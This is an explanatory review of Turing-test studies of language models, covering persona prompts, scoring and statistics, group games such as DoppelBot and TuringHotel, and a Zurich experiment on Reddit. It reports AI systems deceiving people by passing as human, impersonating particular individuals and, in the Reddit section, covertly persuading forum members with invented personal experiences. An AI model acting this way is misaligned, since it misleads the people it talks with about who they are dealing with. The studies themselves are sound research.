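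Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts on seven language models and kept the persona prompt and the two models that did best. The main experiment used new games, so this selection did not inflate the 73 per cent through luck, as picking the best score from a long list would have done. Still, the figure describes the strongest combination they had found, not a typical one. Jones nonetheless said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

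GPT-4o's score of 21 per cent is probably another effect of the prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 students read transcripts of two-party tests and decide whether each witness was human. GPT-4o passed as human 84 per cent of the time when prompted to write informal messages with spelling mistakes, 64 per cent when prompted to be sarcastic, and 30 per cent when told little more than that this was a Turing test. The students judged the real people human 73 per cent of the time. Each transcript had only one witness, so these rates do not carry over directly to a three-party test. Still, changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's score by more than 50 percentage points, so its last place among the language models does not necessarily mean it was the weakest.

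### Tests in which judges caught the machine

Other three-party experiments have had very different results. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, examines one by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten tests. They chatted over WhatsApp with one witness and then the other, with a seven-minute limit, and ChatGPT-4 worked from a single prompt. Giunti objects that ten trials are too few to settle much. Pure guessing is unlikely, since it would produce nine or more correct answers only about 1 per cent of the time, but the result is consistent with a true success rate for the interrogators anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent.

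Temtsin and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for departing from Turing's instructions, and they followed his 1950 paper as closely as they could. They tested GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit and also ran the man–woman game as a baseline. All but one of their interrogators identified the machine.

Judges did better still in a test by a group measuring imitation across many tasks. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 and covers six tasks, with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 short tests. Most of the tasks are very different from Turing's game. In one, a judge sees a caption and decides whether a person or a program wrote it. The conversation task is much closer to Turing's game, and an earlier version of the work, *Can Machines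 Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), describes it in detail.

For that task, the researchers collected conversations of 30 messages between two people, two programs, or one of each, on subjects such as films and sport. Neither participant knew whether the other was a person or a program. Judges then read the conversations and labelled people as human 66 per cent of the time and programs as human 53 per cent of the time, so the programs came fairly close to passing.

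Zhang and colleagues then wrote a phone application for a live three-party test. The judge asked a question, a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo each answered, and after 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges the judge said which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the researchers asked the human witnesses to pretend to be machines. Yet the same generation of ChatGPT had been a better imitator than most of the other programs when judges only read its conversations.

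The researchers give several reasons for the contrast. Judges in the live test chose their own subjects and asked pointed, often personal questions. Some of the model's replies identified it as an AI. People typed on phones, and the model's replies differed from theirs in length and speed even after the researchers set word limits and added delays.

The judges' questions probably mattered more than the live format. Rathi and colleagues found that students who questioned a witness were right 64 per cent of the time and students who only read the transcripts were right 60 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Those transcripts came from real interrogations, so the readers benefited from someone else's questions. By contrast, nobody was trying to catch a machine in the conversations that Zhang and colleagues collected, or in the interviews that Colby's psychiatrists read in 1972.

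### Explaining the gap

Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo more than 90 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.5 playing a character only 27 per cent of the time. Much of this gap appears within Jones and Bergen's experiment, which had one set of rules and one time limit. Students who faced GPT-4o with the plain prompt were right in 83 per cent of games. An older model, a plain prompt and sharper judges therefore raise accuracy most of the way to the high scores of the other experiments. The rest of the gap could be partly luck, because those experiments ran so few tests.

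The prompt probably explains more of this than the model does. With the plain prompt, students caught even GPT-4.5 in 72 per cent of games. With a persona, GPT-4 was judged human 54 per cent of the time in the two-party test of 2024, although that format is easier for the machine. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators said they had recognised ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the person did. A character who is young, casual and not very knowledgeable corrects that fault. The age of the model must have mattered most for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was still identified despite having a personal profile to work from.

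Conversation length seems to have mattered less. Restrepo Echavarría allowed only two minutes more than Jones and Bergen, and Zhang and colleagues' judges made no mistakes even though some of their conversations ended after one exchange. When Jones and Bergen tripled the length of their games, LLaMa's win rate among online workers fell by at most nine points. Having no time limit might help judges more than a 15-minute limit does, because they can keep going until something looks wrong.

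The tests also differed in how messages reached the judge. Jones and Bergen's software delayed the machine's replies, as in their two-party test, and showed both witnesses at once in matching windows. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators chatted with one witness and then the other, so they had to compare them from memory or by scrolling back. That should have made their task harder, so it cannot explain why they did so well. Clues from the timing and length of messages could explain part of Zhang and colleagues' result.

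Jones and Bergen measured the effect of the prompt directly, but the other comparisons here are between experiments that differ in several ways at once. The high detection rates are still good evidence about the models of 2023 and the prompts they were given, but weak evidence that a properly run three-party test will expose every language model.

### A test in Finnish

The passes in Jones and Bergen's experiments all came from Americans chatting in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. For Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance, and they registered this prediction before collecting any data. Models have much less Finnish to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Segersven and Henttonen also had experience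 of imitation games between people, which sociologists use to find out whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. In one of these games, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026, each acting as judge in one game and as human witness in another at the same time. The judge typed each question to both a person and the model, and their answers appeared together. The judge said which answer was the human's after each pair, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, although judges asked only about five questions on average.

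The prediction failed. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and three judges were too unsure to count either way. Verdicts on single questions were similar, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. With only 33 firm verdicts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 68 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the accuracy Temtsin and colleagues found, and the Finnish judges also had no time limit.

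The design helped the model in two ways. Both answers appeared at once, so the judge could not compare response times, and the software told the model to write about as many words as the person had. Zhang and colleagues thought such differences had helped their judges get a perfect score. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to compare what the witnesses write, but it makes the test easier for the machine than an ordinary chat would be.

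Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions for a model playing the impostor, rather than inventing a character themselves. They added only the rule about length. GPT-4.5 had needed researchers to tell it how to seem human, and its win rate of 36 per cent with the plain prompt was the main evidence that models could not work this out for themselves. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, at least when asked to plan its performance first. The two experiments differ too much to show whether the newer model or the extra planning step explains the result.

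### Imitating one person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) narrowed the target from a typical human to one particular person. In its Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator knows the target personally and has to tell the target from an impersonator. All three share one chat room for up to ten minutes and discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The target talks naturally while the impersonator tries to talk like the target.

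The set problem partly serves to keep the interrogator from asking, for example, what he or she gave the target as a birthday present. The researchers warned players that they would forfeit the prize money for a round if they asked personal questions off the topic. As in the first Loebner contest, the rule keeps the game from ending at once by excluding the interrogator's most effective questions. The interrogator then has to rely mostly on style, personality and whatever facts come up in passing.

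After trying the game with ten groups of three people, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a co-author, using a language model that could search ten years of the co-author's private messages. Twenty of the co-author's friends and colleagues took part. The system played 20 rounds against the real co-author, and interrogators chose the co-author in 13 of them. The system's win rate was 35 per cent, about the same as GPT-4.5's with the plain prompt when it only had to seem human.

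Wellyanto and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a machine can imitate a person better than that person's friends can, but only ten rounds addressed this question. In those rounds, the system took the absent author's place and a friend played the impersonator, so the interrogator was choosing between two impostors. Interrogators picked the system seven times. Guessing would produce seven or more about one time in six, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

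The ten rounds are nevertheless close to Turing's man–woman game, the version that Sterrett preferred, because the friend had to pretend too. In most other three-party tests, only the machine has to pretend.

People who know the person being imitated well are probably much harder to fool than these figures suggest. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The machine's replies failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The San Diego students may have had a weaker form of the acquaintances' advantage, because they knew the witness's surroundings but not the witness.

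### The age of the models

The newest of these models, ChatGPT 5.2 in the Finnish test, came out in December 2025 and was about a year behind those in use at the end of 2026. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and LLaMa-3.1-405B from July 2024. Jones and Bergen used a preview of GPT-4.5 from February 2025 and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The models that judges caught most easily, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, date from 2023.

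Newer models would not necessarily score higher. GPT-4.5 was far more capable than ELIZA but, with the plain prompt, hardly more convincing. A more capable model can follow a persona prompt more closely or write a better one, as ChatGPT 5.2 may have done, but it also has more knowledge to hide. Jones and Bergen also expect results to shift as people revise their ideas of how machines and other people write, so repeating the 2025 experiment with the same models might give different results.

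*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reported a more recent test in which all seven judges were chatbots. They identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This is weak evidence of how well people would do against the same participants, because language models can be poor judges. When Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts their students had read, it was significantly less accurate than the students.

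## How the results are scored and compared with chance

The chance level, the score a judge would get by guessing, depends on the format of the test. A judge who is right 40 per cent of the time does worse than chance in a three-party test, where guessing gives 50 per cent, but twice as well as chance when picking one machine out of five suspects, where guessing gives 20 per cent. A score also has a margin of error, and it depends on the judge's habits and the number of machines in the game as well as the judge's skill.

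### Chance levels by format

In a two-party test, a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whatever share of the witnesses are machines. A three-party test has two possible answers, one of them correct, so chance is again 1/2. In a three-party test, the machine's win rate and the judge's accuracy add up to 100 per cent, so GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent means that judges were right in 27 per cent of games. In a two-party test, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of its games and were therefore right about it in 46 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were right about people.

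Some researchers use a scale on which chance is zero. Segersven and Henttonen calculate an identification ratio by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by all verdicts, including the undecided. The ratio runs from −1 to 1. Their Finnish judges gave 17 right and 16 wrong verdicts out of 36, a ratio of 0.03.

Suppose one of the n players in a group test is a machine, and each person has to identify it. A judge who is also a player can rule themselves out, so a random guess among the other n − 1 players is right 1/(n − 1) of the time. The Turing Game (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*) has two people and one chatbot, so chance is 1/2. With six players, it falls to 1/5. An outsider reading the same six-player chat has six suspects, so chance is 1/6.

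In other group tests, participants must judge everyone else without knowing how many machines are present. In a group of n, each of the n − 1 others may be human or machine, which gives 2^(n−1) possible answers. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put four participants in each room and asked them to identify exactly which of the others were human. With three others to judge, there are eight possible answers, so chance is 12.5 per cent. If the experimenters scored each verdict separately, chance would be 50 per cent, so readers need to know which score a study reports.

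The 1/8 figure also depends on the judge guessing evenly among the eight answers. If 70 per cent of the participants are machines, a judge who labels everyone a machine without reading the conversation will get all three labels right about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### Margins of error

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 three-party games, or 72.8 per cent. The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with another 254 games. For a win rate p in n games, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.728 × 0.272/254), or about 2.8 percentage points.

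A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, in this case from 67 to 78 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 experiments out of 100. Since 50 per cent is far outside this interval, guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's result.

LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt won 49 of 108 games with students, or 45 per cent, with an interval of 36 to 55 per cent. This result is compatible with guessing, but also with students picking the real person nearly two times in three.

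Adding the online workers' games gives 139 wins in 247, or 56 per cent, with an interval from 50.1 to 62.5. Whether this differs significantly from chance depends on the method of calculation. The usual test works out how often pure guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50 per cent, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant if that figure is below 5 per cent. A quick approximation gives 4.9 per cent and an exact calculation gives about 5.6, a gap too small to support any substantive conclusion.

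LLaMa did much better with online workers than with students, so its average of 56 per cent would have changed with a different mix of judges.

### Several games by one judge

The formula for the standard error assumes that games are independent. Games with the same judge are not independent, because someone who takes spelling mistakes as a sign that they are talking to a human will probably do so every time. Ten verdicts from one judge therefore carry less information than one verdict from each of ten judges, and a confidence interval calculated without accounting for this is too narrow.

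The correction depends on how similar each judge's verdicts are. If each judge gives m verdicts and the correlation between any two verdicts from the same judge is r, dividing the total number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)r gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose 30 judges give ten verdicts each and r is 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the 300 verdicts are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. For a result near 50 per cent, the margin of error grows from 5.7 percentage points to 9.5.

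This matters most for public games, where the same person can play many times. The 1,979 people who played Jones and Bergen's online game in 2023 completed 6,845 games, and Jannai and colleagues did not limit how often a person could play "Human or Not?".

Researchers have handled repeated judgements from the same person in several ways. In the later two-party experiment with GPT-4, Jones and Bergen gave each interrogator only one game. Segersven and Henttonen combined each judge's verdicts on single questions into one score, so they tested 36 scores instead of 178 verdicts. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,205 judgements from 203 participants with a regression that grouped the judgements by participant.

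The three-party experiment is less exposed to this problem than its total of 1,023 games from 284 people suggests. Jones and Bergen scheduled each interrogator for one game against GPT-4.5 and one against LLaMa, both with the persona prompt, so the verdicts on each came from different interrogators. But the same people also served as human witnesses in four games each, and an unusually dull or lively person could have affected several results. The intervals above are therefore probably slightly too narrow. GPT-4.5's result would stay above chance after any plausible correction, but even a small one would widen LLaMa's pooled interval, which starts at 50.1 per cent, enough to include chance.

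### Failing to find a difference

Many claims that a machine has passed rest on the criterion that judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance. Segersven and Henttonen wrote this criterion into their plan before the Finnish test, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed by it. However, the criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment. If seven of ten judges are right, the result is compatible with guessing and the machine passes, but if 70 of 100 are right, guessing is practically ruled out and the machine fails, even though the judges were equally accurate. With 33 firm verdicts, as in Finland, an experiment would more often than not fail to distinguish judges whose true accuracy was 65 per cent from judges who were guessing.

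Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem, which Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had raised in 1995. Their ELIZA control partly addresses it by showing that the interrogators were not simply guessing and that the experiment can detect at least some differences between people and machines.

But ELIZA's win rate was 27 points below chance, and a method that detects a gap that large may still miss one of ten points. If LLaMa's true win rate with students had been 40 per cent, a test on 108 games would have failed to find it significantly below chance about one time in three.

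Jones and Bergen also note that interrogators who took GPT-4 for a human in the two-party experiment were 73 per cent confident on average. This suggests that they had reasons for their verdicts and were not guessing, but it does not suggest that the reasons were good. In the same experiment, more confident interrogators tended to be less accurate when the witness was a real person.

### Equivalence tests

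To show that a win rate is close to 50 per cent, an experimenter has to decide in advance how close is close enough. Suppose the margin is ten points, so any true rate between 40 and 60 per cent is close enough. An equivalence test tries to rule out both true rates of 40 per cent or less and those of 60 per cent or more. The experimenter does this by calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, and checking that all of it lies between 40 and 60 per cent. With this test, a small experiment puts the machine at a disadvantage, because the interval will be too wide to fit within those limits.

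With a ten-point margin, such a test needs about 270 independent games. The standard error is then about three points and the interval extends five points each way, so the observed rate must fall between 45 and 55 per cent. If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, this happens in 90 per cent of experiments, which is called 90 per cent power. A true rate of 53 or 54 per cent would require more games. Halving the margin to five points quadruples the number, to about 1,080.

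None of LLaMa's results with the persona prompt meets this standard. The 90 per cent interval runs from 37 to 53 per cent for the students, from 51 to 61 for all the five-minute games and from 49 to 62 for the 15-minute games. The students' interval extends too low. The other two extend too high, which means LLaMa may have been more convincing than the people it played against.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine should fail for being too convincing. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never outperform people and that its best possible score is 50 per cent. On that view the two-sided test is the right one, and GPT-4.5 fails it badly with 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen require only that the machine do no worse than people. The matching test has no upper limit, so a machine passes if its whole interval lies above 40 per cent. GPT-4.5 passes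 easily, and so does LLaMa in the pooled five-minute games and in the 15-minute games, but not with the students alone.

When the win rate is clearly above 50 per cent, the experimenter also doesn't have to prove that no difference exists, because there is a difference and it favours the machine. GPT-4.5's result is therefore much stronger evidence than LLaMa's, at least for the claim that judges could not pick out the person.

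### Skill and the habit of answering "human"

In a two-party test, a machine's score rises if judges get worse at spotting machines or if they simply say "human" more often, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects. Psychologists separate them with a measure called d′ ("d prime"). Jones and Bergen used it to check their analysis of which interrogators did best in the public game.

The measure needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of machines that judges call machines, and the false alarm rate is the share of people that they call machines. The formula is

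d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A judge who calls people and machines "machine" equally often has a d′ of zero, whether that is 10 per cent of the time or 90.

In the two-party experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and real people human 67 per cent of the time, so the hit rate was 46 per cent and the false alarm rate 33 per cent. The z-scores for these rates are −0.10 and −0.44, and the difference between them gives a d′ of 0.34. The table compares this value with those for the other machines in that experiment and the bots in "Human or Not?".

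| Machine | Machines called machines | People called machines | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46% | 33% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Bots in "Human or Not?" | 60% | 27% | 0.87 |
| ELIZA | 78% | 33% | 1.21 |

The interrogators were slightly better than chance at telling GPT-4 from people, but their bias towards answering "human" partly hid this. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have judged GPT-4 human about 43 per cent of the time and people about 57 per cent. GPT-4 would then have looked less successful, even though the interrogators were no better at detecting it. The estimate of d′ is rough because it rests on about 100 games with GPT-4 and 100 with people. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 0.7.

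A d′ from a two-party test also predicts a witness's win rate in a three-party test, if the judge picks whichever witness seems more human and the usual bell-curve assumptions hold. ELIZA's d′ of 1.21 predicts a win rate of about 20 per cent, and its actual rate a year later, with different judges, was 23 per cent. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 predicts about 40 per cent.

Calculating d′ for a single judge requires an adjustment, because a judge who has met one machine and correctly identified it has a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which Z is infinite. Jones and Bergen therefore added half a success to each count and one game to each total, which changes a score of one out of one from 100 to 75 per cent.

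Jones and Bergen point out that comparing a machine with people may be unfair, since only the machine has to deceive. This matters when measuring how well the machine plays, but not when testing whether judges can tell it from a person.

### What a verdict is worth

The probability that a verdict of "machine" is right depends on the judge's skill and on how common machines are (the base rate).

In 1,000 games of "Human or Not?", players would meet about 380 bots and 620 people. At the rates given above, they would correctly identify 228 of the bots and mistake 167 of the people for bots. A "bot" verdict would therefore be right 58 per cent of the time, and a "human" verdict about 75 per cent.

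The table shows what happens if the players keep the same skill and habits and only the share of bots changes.

| Share of bots | "Bot" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 94% |
| 1% | 2% | 99% |

When bots are rare, most of those accused of being bots are people. The overall accuracy doesn't show this. With 10 per cent bots, it would be 72 per cent, slightly higher than the 68 per cent the players achieved, but someone who always answered "human" would be right 90 per cent of the time.

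Judges also answer differently when they notice how often the witness is a machine. In Jones and Bergen's public game, players often met one machine after another because nobody else was online, and some said they had begun to expect a machine. Jones and Bergen dropped the 2,104 games in which the interrogator had faced machines three times running. Of the 4,730 games they analysed, 83 per cent still had a machine as the witness, so a player who always answered "machine" would have been right 83 per cent of the time. The machines would probably have scored higher if half the witnesses had been people.

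### Majority votes

Several judges can do better than one if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that five judges in a three-party test are each right 60 per cent of the time and the majority decides. Exactly three will be right 34.6 per cent of the time, exactly four 25.9 per cent, and all five 7.8 per cent, so the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time.

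Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have, even a tendency to be wrong. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right only 27 per cent of the time. A majority of five such judges, deciding independently, would be right about 13 per cent of the time, so a jury would have taken GPT-4.5 for a human even more often.

The gain also disappears if four of the judges always copy the first, because the majority is then right only as often as that one judge, 60 per cent of the time. If each of the four instead copies the first judge half the time and otherwise decides alone, the majority is right about 62 per cent of the time, which leaves less than a quarter of the original gain of eight points.

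Copying also makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. Five judges would be unanimous in 9 per cent of games if they voted independently, but in 34 per cent with this amount of copying. Even without copying, one misleading message may fool all the judges who read the same conversation. Secret ballots prevent judges from following each other's votes, but not from following accusations made earlier in a shared chat.

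When a group votes on several suspects, the machine loses if it receives more votes than anyone else, even without a majority. Judges who are each right less than half the time can therefore still catch it if their mistaken votes are spread over different people. If one false accusation persuades everyone, those votes all go to the same person and the machine escapes.

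## Group conversations with hidden machines

When several people and machines share one chat, each person judges the others and is judged by them. The interrogator in a three-party test asks the questions and never has to convince anyone that he or she is human. In a group, a person who only asks questions gives the others little evidence of being human, and they may vote that this person is a machine.

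Players in a group chat also see the same messages. In Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments, neither witness could see the other's conversation, so the machine had to answer every question unaided. In a group chat, it can wait until a person has answered and then write something similar. But one player's good question lets everyone judge the answers, and if the machine tells two players different stories, both can see it. People can cooperate by vouching for each other or agreeing on a suspect, but they can also accuse one another, and a machine can join in.

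Group conversations test whether a machine can judge when to speak, which one-to-one chats do not. A machine can reply to every message in a one-to-one chat, but doing so in a group would soon give it away, because people let many messages pass without a reply.

### The Turing Game

The smallest group test has two people and one chatbot. A team in Linz, Austria, launched such a game at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024, according to the abstract of *The Turing Game*, and has also run it online. Michal Lewandowski, Simon Schmid and colleagues describe the rules and early results in the workshop volume that Alon and colleagues edited.

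The two people and the machine know one another only by colour and write messages of up to 255 characters. Nobody is the interrogator, and there is no time limit. Each person can accuse one of the other two players at any point but cannot take the accusation back, and the game ends when both people have made one. They win if both accuse the machine, and otherwise both lose. A person who has spotted the machine therefore still has to seem human to the other person, while the machine tries to do the same.

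People won 76 per cent of the games that ended in a win or a loss, far more than the 25 per cent expected if both partners had guessed independently at random. A win required both partners to be right, so the average player's accuracy could have been anywhere from 76 per cent, if both partners were wrong in every loss, to 88 per cent, if only one was.

However, only 63 per cent of games ended in a win or a loss. In another 25 per cent, one of the people surrendered, and players presumably abandoned the remaining 12 per cent. A player might surrender out of boredom or because the machine was too hard to spot. If every surrender counted as a loss, the people's win rate would fall from 76 to 54 per cent, still about twice what guessing would produce.

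People's win rate rose with game length up to about three minutes, then levelled off at around 80 per cent. Some games lasted 25 minutes. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that time limits force players to guess. But players chose when to vote, so the long games probably include many in which the machine was unusually convincing. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment is better evidence about the effect of time, because its interrogators could not finish early.

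Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, but the Linz team gives the most weight to its best players. Each player's score is roughly the ratio of wins to losses over the last 100 games, with 11 added to both numbers so that a newcomer starts at one and a few lucky wins make little difference. A game counts towards a chatbot's rating only if both people have scores above one, and higher scores give the game more weight. This weighting lowered the win rate of a chatbot called AllTalker from 25 to 12 per cent. But the strong players had practised on the same three chatbots, so they may have learned those programs' habits more than how to recognise machines in general. Lewandowski and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few games to analyse.

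One of the chatbots played James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan. Its instructions were to answer whenever someone mentioned it or asked the chat a general question, and otherwise to decide whether it needed to reply. The team concluded that language models could not yet take part in group discussions at a human level. That may be true of these chatbots, but the team did not test them in one-to-one chats, so the group setting may not be the reason they failed.

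### TuringHotel

In TuringHotel, which Di Maio and colleagues presented in March 2026, the machines are judges too. Software sorts the participants into rooms of four and renames them A, B, C and D. They chat for three minutes on any subject, and then each has to name the humans in the room. They do not know how many machines to expect. After each round, the software puts them into new rooms.

Seventeen people took part, along with 19 machine guests built on four small language models that anyone can download. The largest had about 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 405 billion for LLaMa-3.1-405B in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Human judges were 72.1 per cent accurate, and machine judges were 46.9 per cent accurate.

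How good these scores are depends on what counts as a correct answer. Di Maio and colleagues write that a judge had to name all the humans and nobody else. If so, chance is 12.5 per cent, and the human judges did almost six times as well as that and the machine judges almost four times. Yet the researchers describe the machine judges as poor and too ready to call other machines human.

Their other figures also suggest that they scored each verdict separately. They give a separate accuracy for each of the four models, which is hard to calculate from answers about whole rooms. They also report that the human judges had a precision of 50 per cent (the share of guests named as human who were human) and a recall of 65.8 per cent (the share of humans the judges found). Both measures apply to single verdicts. If the accuracy does too, chance is 50 per cent, so the human judges were moderately good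 and the machine judge was no better than chance.

Even 50 per cent may be too low a standard, because someone who called every guest a machine would have matched the judges' accuracy of 72.1 per cent. The judges' precision was 50 per cent, so they mistook one machine for a human for every human they correctly identified. Adding the humans they missed makes the total number of mistakes equal to the number of humans. Since 27.9 per cent of the verdicts were mistakes, humans must have made up 27.9 per cent of the guests judged, and machines the other 72.1 per cent.

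The judges had some skill, although the accuracy score alone does not show it. The same figures imply that they judged 66 per cent of the humans to be human, but only about 25 per cent of the machines. This calculation assumes that the researchers pooled all the verdicts and that precision and recall refer to finding humans. The researchers treat the figures that way in their discussion, although in one caption they say that the figures refer to finding machines. In Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment, judges took ELIZA for a human 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as the judges here did with these machines.

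The experiment was also small, and 13 of the 17 people worked or studied in computing. The machines wrote most of the messages, which left the judges with less human writing for comparison.

### DoppelBot

In the game DoppelBot, each machine impersonates one of the people in the chat. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues tested it with American middle-school pupils, mainly at a summer camp (*Detecting AI Impostors*, 2026).

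Three to five pupils play with an equal number of machines. Each pupil first enters a name, school year, favourite animal, hobby and fun fact, which the software passes to the machine imitating that pupil. All the players then get code names. Each round lasts 100 seconds and opens with a question that everyone must answer, such as which superpower they would like. The pupils still in the game then vote, and a player who receives a majority of the votes is out. If nobody does, everyone stays. There are as many rounds as pupils, and the pupils win by removing every machine. In the study, three pupils had three rounds to remove three machines, so they could win only if every vote removed a machine.

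Each pupil starts out certain only of their own identity. If two players claim to be Carlos, the real Carlos knows which of them is the machine, but the others have to work it out. The pupils therefore have to persuade one another as well as spot the machines.

On the first day, 79.3 per cent of the pupils' votes went to machines. The pupils then filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the software used the answers to make their doubles more convincing. By several measures, the machines' messages became more like those of the pupils they were imitating, but on the second day 86.7 per cent of the votes went to machines.

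The difference has a p-value of .10, so if the pupils had not improved, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Schumacher and colleagues also analysed 215 individual votes with a regression that allowed for differences between pupils, and found a significant improvement on the second day. But pupils discussed suspects before voting, so votes in the same game were not independent, and the researchers acknowledge that some pupils may have followed the group.

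The machines were probably no easier to spot on the second day. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without time pressure identified them with about 92 per cent accuracy for each day. The pupils may have learned how the machines behaved, but they may also have got to know one another. One pupil said the players had been strangers at first and became acquainted during the game. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison group, such as pupils who played with new strangers on the second day.

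Both percentages are also less impressive than they look, because it was easy to vote for a machine. At the start of a game with three pupils and three machines, three of a pupil's five suspects are machines, so a random vote would pick one 60 per cent of the time. A pupil could also vote correctly by naming their own double, without working out anything about the other players.

The machines ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. Schumacher and colleagues also gave the transcripts to this model and two others and asked them which players were human. Even the best result was only slightly better than labeling every player human. Machine judges had also done badly in TuringHotel.

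### Bots and students on Mastodon

Two years earlier, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) had run a slower group test in *LLMs Among Us*, using a private site built with Mastodon, social-network software that works much like Twitter. They created ten characters and had GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2 each play all ten, which made 30 bots. In three four-day rounds, the bots and a group of students commented on political news. The students knew that bots were present but not how many. After each round, they filled in a form listing a sample of accounts and ticked those they thought were bots. Twenty-six students returned 36 forms, because some took part twice.

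The students also had to play characters, using the same descriptions as the bots. One was a seven-year-old Syrian girl who wrote about the war in a polished, almost scripted style. Another was a journalist modelled on a fake American account that Russian operatives had run. Because the students were playing roles too, the bots were harder to pick out than they would have been among people writing as themselves.

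The students were right about only 42 per cent of the accounts, because about 71 per cent were bots and most students ticked only a few boxes. An unticked box counted as a verdict of "human". The results for the separate models imply that the students ticked about 23 per cent of the bots and 9 per cent of the people, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A student who ticked every box would have scored about 71 per cent.

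The choice of character affected detection far more than the choice of model did. The bots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, which was a serious handicap.

Later studies asked people only to read such discussions, with no chance to question the participants. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to pick out the bots' posts in discussion threads, and the readers did poorly. Bouleimen and colleagues had people compare whole Reddit-style discussions, some real and some written entirely by language models. These readers failed to identify the human discussion 39 per cent of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

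### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without the members' knowledge. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a mark called a delta. The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), measures persuasion by how often the accounts' comments earned a delta.

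For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The team compared three ways of writing the replies.

| Writer of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Language model given only the post | 17% |
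| Language model also given a personal profile of the post's author | 18% |
| Language model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human members of the forum | 3% |

These rates may not be reliable. The team commented on 1,061 posts but left out more than half because they had since disappeared from the forum, possibly for reasons connected with how the discussion went. Some of the accounts also invented personal experiences to support their arguments. The results remain unpublished. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can persuade. In its experiments with recruited participants, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

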